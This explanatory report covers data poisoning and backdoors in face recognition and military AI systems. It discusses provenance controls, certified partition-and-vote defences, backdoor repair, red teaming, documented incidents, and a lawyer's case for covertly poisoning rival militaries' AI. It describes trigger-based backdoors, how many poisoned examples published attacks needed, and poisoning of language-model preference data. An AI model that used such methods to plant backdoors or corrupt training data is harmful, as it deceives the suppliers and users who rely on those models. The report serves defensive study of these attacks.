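Inspection and testing can both miss poison, so a supplier also needs controls that keep false data out and training methods that limit the effect of whatever gets in.

### One photograph on its way into the training set

When a supplier of face recognition software wants to add a photograph to its training set, the joint guidance that the NSA and its partner agencies published in May 2025 recommends controls for every step.

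The supplier first checks the photograph's source. It gets the photograph from a studio it has hired rather than from a web address in a public list, so nobody can replace it by buying a lapsed domain.

The studio computes a hash of the file, and the supplier computes it again on arrival. If somebody swapped the photograph on the way, the two codes differ and the supplier discards it. But an attacker who can swap the photograph may also be able to swap the hash that comes with it, so the studio signs the hash:

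$$\text{studio: } s = \text{Sign}\big(k_{\text{private}},\, h(\text{photo})\big) \qquad \text{supplier: } \text{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},\, h(\text{photo}),\, s\big)$$

Here $h$ computes the hash and $s$ is the signature. Only the studio has the private key, but anyone can check the signature with the public key.

An engineer at the supplier then crops the photograph. The cropped version goes into the database as a new entry, with a description of the change and the engineer's signature, and the original stays. The database is append-only, so nobody can overwrite an entry. If the engineer also painted green glasses onto Anna's face, an auditor could repeat the crop on the original and see the difference. Access controls limit who can add entries. Before every training run, the supplier checks the database's certificate. The NSA advises suppliers to abort the run and audit the whole database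 if the check fails.

| Control | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Source check | Lapsed domains, anonymous uploads | False data from a trusted source |
| Hash | Changes to a file after its publisher computed the hash | A file that was false from the start |
| Signature | Replacing a file and its hash together | A false file from someone who has the key |
| Append-only record | Secret changes to stored data | Recorded changes that nobody reviews |
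| Access control | Outsiders, and staff without permission | Staff with permission |

A signature proves who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. If a studio employee photographs a stranger in green glasses, labels the picture "Anna" and signs it, the picture passes every check, and the pictures of the smugglers' white-striped vans would too. The NSA guidance makes the same point about content credentials, which are signed records of a picture's origin and edits. Once somebody discovers the fraud, though, the supplier can use the signature to find and remove everything the employee signed.

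An append-only record can conflict with privacy rules, such as the British requirement to delete facial data on people who do not trigger an alert. The guidance accepts that operators may have to delete older material. An agency could delete a picture and keep its hash and source, but an auditor could then no longer inspect the picture.

Ordinary web pages have no trusted original to hash, so the NSA suggests using a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many of them. This approach is weak against a group that can publish the same claim on many sites, as the Pravda network does.

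The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them. This may help against attacks that degrade a whole model, but it is a weak defence against backdoors, which often depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

### Giving each example one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a training method that guarantees a limit on an attacker's influence. They divide the training set into parts, train a separate model on each part, and use the answer that gets the most votes. They assign each example to a part using a number computed from that example alone, so adding an example changes only one model.

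Suppose that 101 models vote on whether a traveller's face matches a watchlist photograph, and that 70 vote "match" and 31 vote "no match". In the worst case, every poisoned example joins a different part and changes that model's vote. Each one then takes a vote away from "match" and gives it to "no match". After $r$ poisoned examples, "match" still wins if

$$70 - r > 31 + r, \quad\text{so}\quad r < 19.5$$

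With 19 added examples, the vote is 51 to 50 and the answer stays the same. A twentieth could reverse it. In general, if the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the largest number of added or removed examples that cannot change the answer is

$$r_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering a photograph that is already in the training set counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part. The guarantee therefore covers only nine altered photographs.

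The guarantee also applies if the poison is already in the data. If the supplier's data contain up to 19 poisoned photographs and the vote is 70 to 31, models trained without those photographs would have given the same answer, though it could still be wrong. This holds even if the photographs planted a backdoor and the traveller is wearing the green glasses that trigger it. Each face has its own margin, and with a vote of 55 to 46 the guarantee covers only four added examples.

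The guarantee doesn't cover anything the models share. If all 101 start from the same downloaded network, they can all inherit its backdoor.

### The cost in accuracy and computation

Each of the 101 models learns from about 1% of the data, so it is less accurate than a single model trained on all of it. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi. The last column gives how many examples can be added or removed while half of the test images still have a correct and guaranteed answer.

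| Training set | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 50,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| The same pictures | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| The same signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models makes larger margins possible, but if each model has too little data, the models disagree and the margins shrink.

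Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories. A single model was right 52.5% of the time, three models together 35.9%, and sixteen 18.3%. The sixteen were smaller networks, so training them took 2.9 hours instead of 5.3, but classifying 50,000 pictures took 119 seconds instead of 15. A camera system would need this extra time for every face. Its accuracy would probably also fall a lot, because telling thousands of people apart is more like this test than like reading digits.

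The guarantee reduces accuracy much less if only the labels are in doubt. In a second version of the method, Levine and Feizi train every model on all the images and divide only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models, accuracy on the small pictures was 89.0%, and the predictions for half of the test images were guaranteed against up to 392 changed labels. This version would suit a supplier that films its own street scenes and pays crowd workers to label them.

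Other guarantees can need even more computation. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) trains 10,000 models for handwritten digits and 1,000 for small pictures. Some kinds of data can be split into only a few parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies models that classify items by their links to other items. When an attacker could poison both labels and links, the researchers could use only about ten parts, which gave almost no useful guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

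*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example to train several models, according to a fixed plan. Further gains from this approach may be small. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition-and-vote training is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models need as few examples as possible to learn the task.

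### Nineteen examples and the published attacks

A defence that tolerates up to 19 added examples would cover Shafahi and colleagues' attack, which used one poisoned picture of a dog, and the attack in which Chen and colleagues used five noisy photographs to make a network misidentify one person. It would not cover Chen and colleagues' glasses attack (57 pictures), Souly and colleagues' attack (250 documents) or the T-shirt backdoor (roughly 500 pictures).

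Those attacks could still fail against a group of models. The guarantee assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote, but a backdoor usually needs many. If the data were divided among 101 models, each would train on only two or three of the 250 poisoned documents.

Wang and Feizi measured how well sixteen models resist poisoning that uses a black square as the trigger. Sixteen models cannot guarantee an answer against more than eight changes to the training data, but they still reduced the success of larger attacks.

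| Poisoned images | Success against one model | Success against sixteen models |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70% | 23% |
| 64 | 85% | 57% |
| 128 | 95% | 84% |
| 384 | 98% | 97% |

Using a group of models can also limit the effect of poison on language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an attack that manipulated 10% of the preference-training data to target particular subjects, such as Donald Trump. In one test, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against a group of 20.

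A supplier with good provenance records could also send everything from one contributor to the same model. The guarantee would then hold up to a certain number of dishonest contributors rather than a certain number of false examples, as long as one person couldn't pose as many. Wang and Feizi mention a published method that divides data by time instead and guarantees answers against attacks that start late or don't last long.

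### Repairing a model

A supplier that finds a backdoor in a finished model can try to remove it. Fine-tuning on checked data may only weaken the backdoor, as it did with Ma and colleagues' T-shirt backdoor. Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, but those neurons may also help with ordinary inputs.

Reese and colleagues describe a more drastic form of retraining, called selective amnesia. It first trains the model on clean examples with random labels until the model loses both its ordinary ability and the backdoor, then restores the ordinary ability with a small set of correctly labelled examples. They report that this worked better than leading earlier defences on image and language tasks and did not require knowing the trigger.

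The TrojAI programme scored repairs by their fidelity, which combines the fall in attack success rate (ASR) with the accuracy that remains:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 99% to 94% has a fidelity of about $0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.76$. For a model without a backdoor, the first factor is 1. The table shows the programme's results for image classifiers.

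| Method | Remaining attack success | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the model's internal signals | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning left clean models with an accuracy of only 51%, so a buyer who prunes as a precaution could ruin a good product. The other two methods leave the backdoor in the model and use a second network to compare the model's internal signals for each input with those for 300 reference images, then reject the input or correct the signals. The report's text gives the correction method a fidelity of 0.94, slightly lower than the figure in its table.

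The researchers trained this second network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of which had backdoors triggered by patches, so it may do worse against other kinds of trigger. It also depends on suitable reference images. In a related test, the remaining attack success rate rose from 18% to 29% when the reference images came from a different subject area.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody has found a way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's ordinary performance. Existing methods reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that the model is clean.

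### Returning to earlier data

A supplier that can't trust a repair can train a new model on data from before the attack, if it has kept dated copies of the training set. Restoring only an old model isn't enough, because the next update would train it on the poisoned data still in storage.

If the supplier knows the trigger, it can find the last clean copy of the training data by repeatedly halving the range. With 64 weekly copies, it first trains a model on the middle copy and tests the trigger. If the backdoor works, the poison was already in that copy; otherwise it arrived later. Six training runs are enough, as long as every copy that contains the poison produces a working backdoor.

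If the trigger is unknown, the supplier has to guess how far back to go, perhaps using the date of a suspicious contributor's first signed contribution. Going back too far also discards clean data, a loss that harms a malware classifier most. If the records identify the contributor, it is better to remove only their examples and retrain on the rest.

### Adding another model or sensor

An agency can also compare the system's output with that of a second model or another kind of sensor. Suppose a backdoor makes one face matcher miss a wanted woman 95% of the time, while a clean matcher from another supplier misses her 10% of the time. If their errors are independent and either matcher can raise an alert, the system misses her $0.95 \times 0.10 = 9.5\%$ of the time. Requiring both to agree raises the miss rate to 95.5%, slightly worse than the backdoored matcher alone.

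How to combine two matchers depends on which error matters more. A border agency that is more concerned about missed detections can let either matcher raise an alert, though this can produce up to twice as many false alerts. A secure building's operator who is more concerned about false matches can require both matchers to agree before the door opens. Neither arrangement helps much if both suppliers trained their matchers on the same poisoned public photographs, but a badge reader doesn't depend on those photographs.

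### Testing a system as an attacker would

A red team is a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a red team or a certification body test AI systems before using them in critical roles. A red team with access to the training process could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the data and see which controls detect it. Without that access, it can test only the finished system.

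The US military's research agency, DARPA, runs a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). It aims to build an exemplary red team with the tools and skills to attack AI systems that the military already uses. According to DARPA, nobody has demonstrated the theoretical attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks on a battlefield remain largely unknown. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, says in a DARPA announcement that there is no well-developed way to assess such systems.

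Bastian argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers have focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data pipeline, the communications or the surroundings. The article describes a plan of about two years, in which the red team would prepare for four months, spend nine months testing unmanned ground vehicles in four exercises, then do the same with drones.

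The latest published step in SABER is a contract with the defence company BAE Systems. An official notice reproduced in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates the award to 1 February 2026, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) puts its value at $3.9 million. None of these accounts reports the result of an exercise, so SABER does not yet provide evidence about how well poisoning works on a battlefield.

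### What a police force can do

A police force that buys a face recognition product doesn't control how the product is trained, but it can still take some measures itself and ask for others in the contract.

| Measure | A force that buys a product | A supplier that controls training |
|---|---|---|
| Source checks, hashes and signatures | Check the delivered file and ask for evidence about the data | Apply them to every example |
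| Partition-and-vote training | Ask whether the supplier uses it | Divide the data and train the models |
| Repair | Ask the supplier | Fine-tune, prune or retrain |
| Rollback | Keep the previous version of the product | Return to earlier data and retrain |
| Second model or sensor | Buy one with different training data | Offer one |
| Adversarial testing | Send volunteers past the camera in glasses, hats and makeup | Also plant test backdoors |

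The NSA wants model providers to explain how they filter their data and to support this with evidence such as test results. A buyer learns more from this than from a certificate that the data contain no known poison. A force's own tests with volunteers cover only the triggers its testers think of. Keeping the previous version of the product helps only if the backdoor arrived with an update.

The police force controls its watchlist, so it can use access controls, digital signatures and an append-only record to detect when somebody deletes a wanted person's entry or swaps a photograph. These controls can't reveal a backdoor in the facial recognition model itself.

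## What has happened outside the laboratory and how likely attacks are

People have tried to corrupt learning systems in public use, but the best-documented cases involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-sharing site. None of the four cases that Hershkovitz presents as real-world poisoning involves a surveillance or military system, and DARPA says that the theoretical attacks on AI have not been demonstrated in operational settings.

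| Case | Who did it | Did false training data change a system in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Tay chatbot, 2016 | Twitter users | Probably, at least in part |
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Spammers | They tried; the effect is unclear |
| Malware-sharing platform, 2020 | Unknown | Unclear |
| Pravda network | Pro-Russian publishers | Unclear; chatbots may only find its pages by searching |
| Lapsed domains and Wikipedia, 2023 | Researchers | No |
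| Stickers that fooled cars | Researchers | No, this was evasion |

### A chatbot, a spam filter and a malware platform

Microsoft's Tay was a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. Hershkovitz recounts that on 23 March 2016 users fed it racist and inflammatory messages, and it soon produced its own. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack and took Tay offline. This is the clearest case of outsiders corrupting a deployed learning system. However, Tay posted some of the offensive messages because users told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. The damage was visible to everyone within hours, so Tay is a poor model for an attack meant to stay hidden.

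Spammers have a lasting motive to poison the filters that block them. Gmail's filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. In 2018, Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts within a few months to mislead the filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate mail. This is label flipping, and it requires only e-mail accounts. Bursztein did not confirm that any of the attempts worked.

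The malware case comes from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one family of ransomware. Somebody had turned one file into many variants with a program that rewrites code, and had uploaded them to a popular malware-sharing platform within a short time. Some of the variants didn't run, but security software still assigned them to the same family. A classifier trained on the platform's files could have learned from these useless examples. The catalogue entry does not establish who uploaded them or why, or whether any classifier got worse.

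### Demonstrations and rumours

Two of Hershkovitz's four cases are research studies. One appears to be the study by Carlini and colleagues, who did not poison anything that other people used. The other is a 2018 study of how false data could mislead a model used in dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. Hershkovitz also writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to contractors and companies aligned with states. His sources for this claim are surveys, a law article and technical papers such as *BadNets*. Judging by their titles, none of them is an incident investigation.

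In two attacks on products that people could buy, researchers used evasion, not poisoning. An article from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes how a team from the Chinese company Tencent made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane by putting inconspicuous stickers on the road. Researchers at McAfee put stickers on speed-limit signs and got a car to accelerate to 85 miles an hour in a 35-mile-an-hour zone.

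In the same article, CSET's Andrew Lohn says that real attackers have probably used such methods already. He bases this on conversations with engineers at AI companies, and says victims are reluctant to talk: "It's more of a nod and a wink." Lohn is well placed to hear about attacks, but he names no victim, and he is talking about attacks on AI in general.

### The directive on "pixel blindness"

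In April 2026, a claim circulated that CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, had issued Emergency Directive 26-34, ordering audits of AI video surveillance in response to an attack called "pixel blindness". Tech Jacks Solutions, which came across the claim through Google's AI model Gemini, judged it likely to be a fabrication, possibly by an AI system (*Unverified Claim*, 2026). The five sources attached to the claim were marketing pages unrelated to any directive, and the company knew of no research on an attack with that name. But its check of CISA's list dated from 4 March, a month before the claim, so it could not rule out a new directive.

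CISA's numbering is better evidence against the claim. An older copy of CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* page shows that emergency and binding operational directives share one sequence of numbers each year, and none listed there is numbered above 04. The 2026 sequence looks the same. HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security* reports directive 26-02, on outdated network equipment. In March, CISA (2026) updated directive 26-03, on Cisco networking products, and on 10 June CISA (2026) issued directive 26-04. An emergency directive in April could hardly have been number 34. The claim is unconfirmed and almost certainly false. Even a genuine directive would not have applied to the military's national security systems, which CISA's directives don't cover.

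### Why the threat may be serious

Hershkovitz argues that poisoning costs the attacker far less than it costs everybody else. An attacker needs only a few lapsed domains, while a supplier that suspects poisoning may have to audit millions of images. Because many companies build on the same public datasets and pretrained models, he estimates that one poisoned release could compromise hundreds of other systems. An enemy could also install a backdoor in peacetime and leave it dormant, then use it once in a crisis, when a missed detection matters most.

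A calculation with invented numbers shows why low odds might not discourage a state. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the target's supplier trains on a certain poisoned dataset, a 50% chance that the backdoor survives later training, and a 50% chance that the trigger works in front of the camera. One attempt then succeeds with probability

$$0.10 \times 0.50 \times 0.50 = 2.5\%$$

If each attempt has a 2.5% chance of success, a state that poisons 50 datasets has a $1-0.975^{50} \approx 72\%$ chance of succeeding at least once, provided that the attempts are independent. They probably aren't, since a supplier with strict source checks would reject most of the datasets. More attempts also make exposure more likely. If each carries a 2% risk of discovery, the state has about a 64% chance of being discovered at least once.

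Hershkovitz expects states to hire criminals and contractors for deniability. He cites the Russian military's use of semi-criminal affiliates in the NotPetya cyberattack, and Chinese-linked networks that paid freelancers to edit Wikipedia. These cases show that states pay others for sabotage and for tampering with public sources, but not that they poison models. He also reports that criminal groups now sell poisoning as a service, which would reduce the skill an attacker needs. His sources for this include a website article about the business model, but he names no seller or customer in the passage.

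### Poisoning as a covert weapon

Some military lawyers have openly discussed using data poisoning. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published in a West Point institute's Articles of War, the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti argues that the United States should secretly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia. An enemy drone might then misidentify American vehicles. He proposes treating such operations as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires the president to approve them in a formal finding and notify Congress.

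Conti thinks a compromised engineer working for the other side would have the best chance of success, though recruiting one would be the hardest and most dangerous method. He says this kind of access is "not hypothetical", but his evidence is that over 90% of Chinese students who complete AI doctorates in the United States stay there, which suggests an opportunity for recruitment but doesn't show that anyone has used it. He writes in a personal capacity and describes no actual operation.

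Conti thinks the attack can succeed without making the enemy's system useless. An army that no longer trusts its targeting software may return to slower human decisions, or keep using the software and make more mistakes. He warns that the United States is exposed to the same tactic because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign data.

### Who else uses the data

The laws of war require armies to distinguish military from civilian targets, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to act only out of military necessity. Conti accepts that these rules don't bind covert action in peacetime, but wants planners to follow them anyway. They could poison a model that recognises military vehicles and leave models for civilian infrastructure alone, or choose a trigger that appears only in a clearly military setting. He concedes that if a poisoned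 enemy system killed civilians, the enemy could blame the United States.

In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Samuel White, a legal researcher at the National University of Singapore, is less confident that planners could contain the harm. White points out that civilian and military organisations share and reuse datasets. False data meant for a targeting system could therefore end up in a hospital's software or an aid agency's supply planning, and might be impossible to remove completely.

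An attacker can limit the spread of poisoned data by having an engineer inside a weapons laboratory alter a dataset that nobody else uses. But even an attack that affects only its intended target can endanger civilians. A model that learns to mistake American armoured vehicles for civilian trucks has become worse at telling the two apart, so it may also mistake civilian trucks for armoured vehicles.

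White's main concern is timing. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, applies once a conflict has begun. If an attacker poisons a dataset years earlier, that law does not cover the act, even if the harm appears during the war. Human rights law may cover some cases, but it is hard to apply across borders or when nobody can identify the attacker.

To fill the gap, White turns to the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that applies humanitarian principles to cases that existing rules don't cover. On the orthodox view, the clause applies only in armed conflict. White suggests extending it to peacetime, so that lawyers would ask whether an attacker could foresee harm to civilian systems and reverse it. He admits that this would create no detailed rules and would not help to identify attackers.

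### Why the danger may be overstated

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to American defence systems than academic research implies. Lohn, who suspects that real attacks have already happened, co-wrote the study. The study, from the research organisation RAND, uses a hypothetical scenario in which American forces use cameras, radar and intercepted communications to look for a valuable enemy asset.

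To test the cameras, the researchers drove a Jeep through foliage and desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They had designed patches to confuse three detectors whose workings they knew completely. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. Printed patches interfered with detection only up to a height of about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. For a military aircraft at a realistic distance, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field.

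Hiding a moving vehicle is harder still. If a patch worked in 99% of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would detect the vehicle on average every

$$\frac{1}{30 \times 0.01} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds}$$

This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Successive frames look similar, so the real gaps between detections could be longer, but a tracking program could still join occasional detections into a route.

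In the other tests, the attacks were easy to counter or cruder methods worked better. Simulated radar reflectors on vehicles reduced a detector's score from 57% to 32%, but retraining it on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. A carefully calculated distortion of speech lowered a program's accuracy at identifying speakers from 82% to 70%, while reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. Zhang and colleagues also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspect that researchers had picked their best examples.

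The study tested evasion, so only part of its argument applies to poisoning. A camera too far away to pick up a printed patch would also miss a backdoor's trigger. But a poisoner doesn't have to find a weakness in somebody else's model, as an evader does, because poisoning creates one. Zhang and colleagues recommend retraining the model to deal with a known patch, but retraining would not help if the new data were also poisoned. They left out attacks that require breaking into a network, partly because an intruder could do something more destructive.

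The 2025 survey *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* likewise finds that ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones if the attacker has access. For example, an attacker who can delete a name from a watchlist has little need for a backdoor. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), which advises the US Air Force on testing, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. Cyber defence is much less useful when the supplier itself downloads the poisoned data.

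*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2021) compared published poisoning attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on details of the test, and that existing methods might not work in realistic settings. The paper also mentions a survey in which companies ranked poisoning as their greatest concern among attacks on machine learning, though that ranking doesn't show how often poisoning happens. In 2024, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners and found that the types of attack researchers study do apply to real systems, but that researchers often assume the attacker has more information than attackers usually do.

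### Objections that newer results have weakened

Souly and colleagues' experiment with 250 documents greatly weakens the objection that an attacker would need an unrealistic share of the data. Graf and colleagues' estimate for comments under web articles also weakens the claim that outsiders can't get enough text into a training set.

Two other objections are now disputed. Le Roux and colleagues disagree with Voth and colleagues about whether poisoned data alone can plant a useful backdoor in a watchlist system. The 2026 experiments on language models gave conflicting results on whether later training removes a backdoor.

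The newer work does much less to answer two practical objections. An outsider has to guess which data a supplier will use, and the camera has to see the trigger. Tests on language models can't settle the second objection.

### How much the lack of cases tells us

A poisoning attack becomes publicly known only if somebody notices the fault, recognises it as an attack and reports it. The NSA's Neal Ziring, quoted in CSET's article, called research on detecting attacks on AI "far less mature" than research on performing them. Hershkovitz says the best detectors do little better than chance at realistic poison rates, but the only study he cites for this concerns programs that write code. Reporting is also a problem. CSET (2023) describes a workshop with Stanford University where experts discussed barriers to sharing accurate information about weaknesses in AI systems.

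Suppose that the chances of these three steps are 30%, 40% and 40%. An attack then becomes public with probability $d = 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.40 \approx 5\%$. If $q$ is the probability, before looking at the record, that somebody has poisoned a surveillance system, then after finding no public case it becomes

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{no public case}) = \frac{q\,(1-d)}{1-q\,d}$$

| Probability before looking | Chance that an attack becomes public | Probability after finding no case |
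|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 49% |
| 50% | 80% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% | 4.8% |

If detection is poor, the absence of known attacks should barely change an estimate of how likely attacks are. The revised probability is never higher than the initial estimate, $q$, so it is always wrong to argue that attacks must be happening because nobody has found any. The public record also probably overrepresents clumsy attacks, such as the one on Tay, because they are easier to notice.

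The starting estimate of an attack's probability therefore has to be based on the attacker's motive and access. It should be high for a spam filter or malware classifier that learns from public submissions, because spammers have already attempted such attacks and can profit within days. It should be much lower for a stranger who wants to fool one particular border camera. For a foreign intelligence service with a recruit inside the supplier, nobody without access to classified information has the evidence for a good estimate.

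## When human judgement stops a poisoned output

Human mediation means that a person with the authority, time and information to reject a system's output reviews it before anyone acts on it. At a border, this person is the officer who decides whether to stop a traveller after an alert. Inspection and testing can both miss poisoning, so the officer may be the last chance to stop a poisoned model from doing harm.

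### The case for a person in between

The case for human mediation rests on four claims: poisoning can get past every technical check, some of the harm it causes is irreversible, a person can consult evidence the attacker has not tampered with, and someone must be accountable for the decision.

Random inspection of the data, accuracy tests and searches for a trigger can all miss poison, so an agency needs a check that doesn't depend on the model. A machine can sometimes provide it. For example, a badge reader can stop a stranger whom a poisoned face matcher mistakes for an employee, and it doesn't get tired. People are most useful when nobody knew in advance which evidence would matter. An officer can notice that a traveller is 20 years younger than the wanted man, or phone the employer the traveller names as a reference.

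How much of the harm can be undone depends on the action. Nobody can undo a missile strike, while a mistaken stop at a port may delay a traveller by half an hour. Arrests lie in between. Angela Lipps spent six months in jail in a case that began with a false face match. According to her lawsuit, covered in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she had lost her home, car and belongings by the time she got out. Waiting for a review can also do lasting harm if a dangerous person gets away in the meantime.

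A backdoor trigger affects the network but not an officer who looks at the faces directly. If the trigger is a pair of green glasses, a poisoned network may give two people wearing them nearly the same template although they look nothing alike, and an officer would probably see the mistake at once. Ordinary false matches are harder to catch because the software picks out people who really do resemble each other. Officers might therefore do better against a crude backdoor than experiments with lookalikes suggest, though none of the experiments described below used a poisoned matcher. An attacker who expects a review can also send someone who resembles the person being impersonated.

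Accountability is a good reason to put a named person in charge of a decision, but it doesn't make the decision more accurate. An officer can explain her reasons to a court and can lose her job for carelessness. But if she had 20 seconds to decide and no way to discover the fault, her approval mostly shifts the blame away from the supplier and the managers who set the pace.

### Twenty false alerts

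Suppose a watchlist photograph happens to show the green glasses that act as a trigger. In one month, innocent travellers wearing these glasses cause 20 false alerts. Five wanted people, whose own photographs show them without glasses, wear them and pass unnoticed. The catch rates in the table are illustrative.

| Reviewer | False alerts caught | False alerts left | Hidden people found |
|---|---|---|---|
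| Nobody | 0 | 20 | 0 of 5 |
| Leans on the score, catches 30% | 6 | 14 | 0 of 5 |
| Judges independently, catches 80% | 16 | 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 0 of 5 |

The reviewer who relies on the score sees "0.91" and looks for a resemblance that would explain it. The independent reviewer ignores the score and examines the faces and the traveller's documents. Neither finds any of the five hidden people, because officers review only alerts and the system raises no alerts for these people.

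Good judgement alone doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. If $N$ is the number of false alerts, then

$$\text{false alerts left} = N\,(1 - t\,e\,a)$$

where $t$ is the share of alerts that the reviewer has time to examine, $e$ is the share of errors that independent evidence exposes when she does examine them, and $a$ is the share of exposed errors on which she can and does refuse to act. The independent reviewer in the table has $t = 1$, $e = 0.8$ and $a = 1$. Suppose that she has time for only half of the alerts, and that her supervisor overrides a quarter of her objections. Her catch rate falls to $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 = 30\%$, the same as that of the colleague who trusts the score.

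Under the formula, a useful review needs time, independent evidence and authority to refuse. Because these factors multiply, an agency can't make up for a missing one with more of another. For example, an officer with excellent evidence still can't stop a poisoned output without the power to let the traveller go.

An attacker can also use up the time officers have to check alerts. If 20 false alerts arrive within an hour and each takes five minutes to examine, one officer can examine 12 of them in that hour. For the other eight, she has to let people through unchecked, detain them without a proper check, or let a queue build up.

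### When a review adds errors

A reviewer can also overrule a system that was right. Suppose the system is wrong in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its errors but overturns a share $o$ of its correct decisions. The review reduces the total number of errors only if

$$\varepsilon\,c > (1-\varepsilon)\,o, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \varepsilon > \frac{o}{c+o}$$

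If the reviewer overturns 1% of correct decisions and catches 80% of errors, she corrects more errors than she introduces only when the system is wrong in more than 1.2% of cases. If she catches only 30% of errors, that threshold rises to 3.2%.

Watchlist alerts easily pass this test, because most of them can be false even without poisoning. Automatic passport gates, by contrast, compare each traveller with the photograph in that traveller's own passport, and nearly all of their decisions are right. A backdoor that a few people use hardly changes $\varepsilon$, so supervising every decision may cause more mistakes than it prevents. Supervision could still be worthwhile if letting in one impostor does much more harm than delaying several honest travellers.

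### Travellers who set off no alert

To find hidden people, an agency has to check some travellers whom the system did not flag. The check must use something other than the suspect model, such as fingerprints or a different face matcher. If $h$ hidden people pass through and officers check a random share $s$ of unflagged travellers, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-s)^h$$

With five hidden people, checking 2% of travellers gives a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and checking 20% gives a 67% chance. Over the three-day deployment at Holyhead, 2% would have meant about 40 people and 20% about 400. Officers would have to check them on the spot, before the system deletes their images.

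Random checks are a slow way to find a rare backdoor, but they give the agency its only direct estimate of how many people the system misses. The agency can concentrate checks where a miss would matter most, as long as some stay random so that an attacker can't learn whom to imitate.

The agency can mix some unflagged faces with the real alerts, so that the officer does not know which pairs the software flagged as a match. Otherwise, the alert itself tells her that the software found a match, even if the screen hides the score. The mixed-in pairs would also show how often she wrongly says "match". The extra comparisons take up her time and involve the faces of people whom nobody suspects.

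### How people treat a machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that it erodes a user's ability to control an AI system, even though a person formally makes the final decision.

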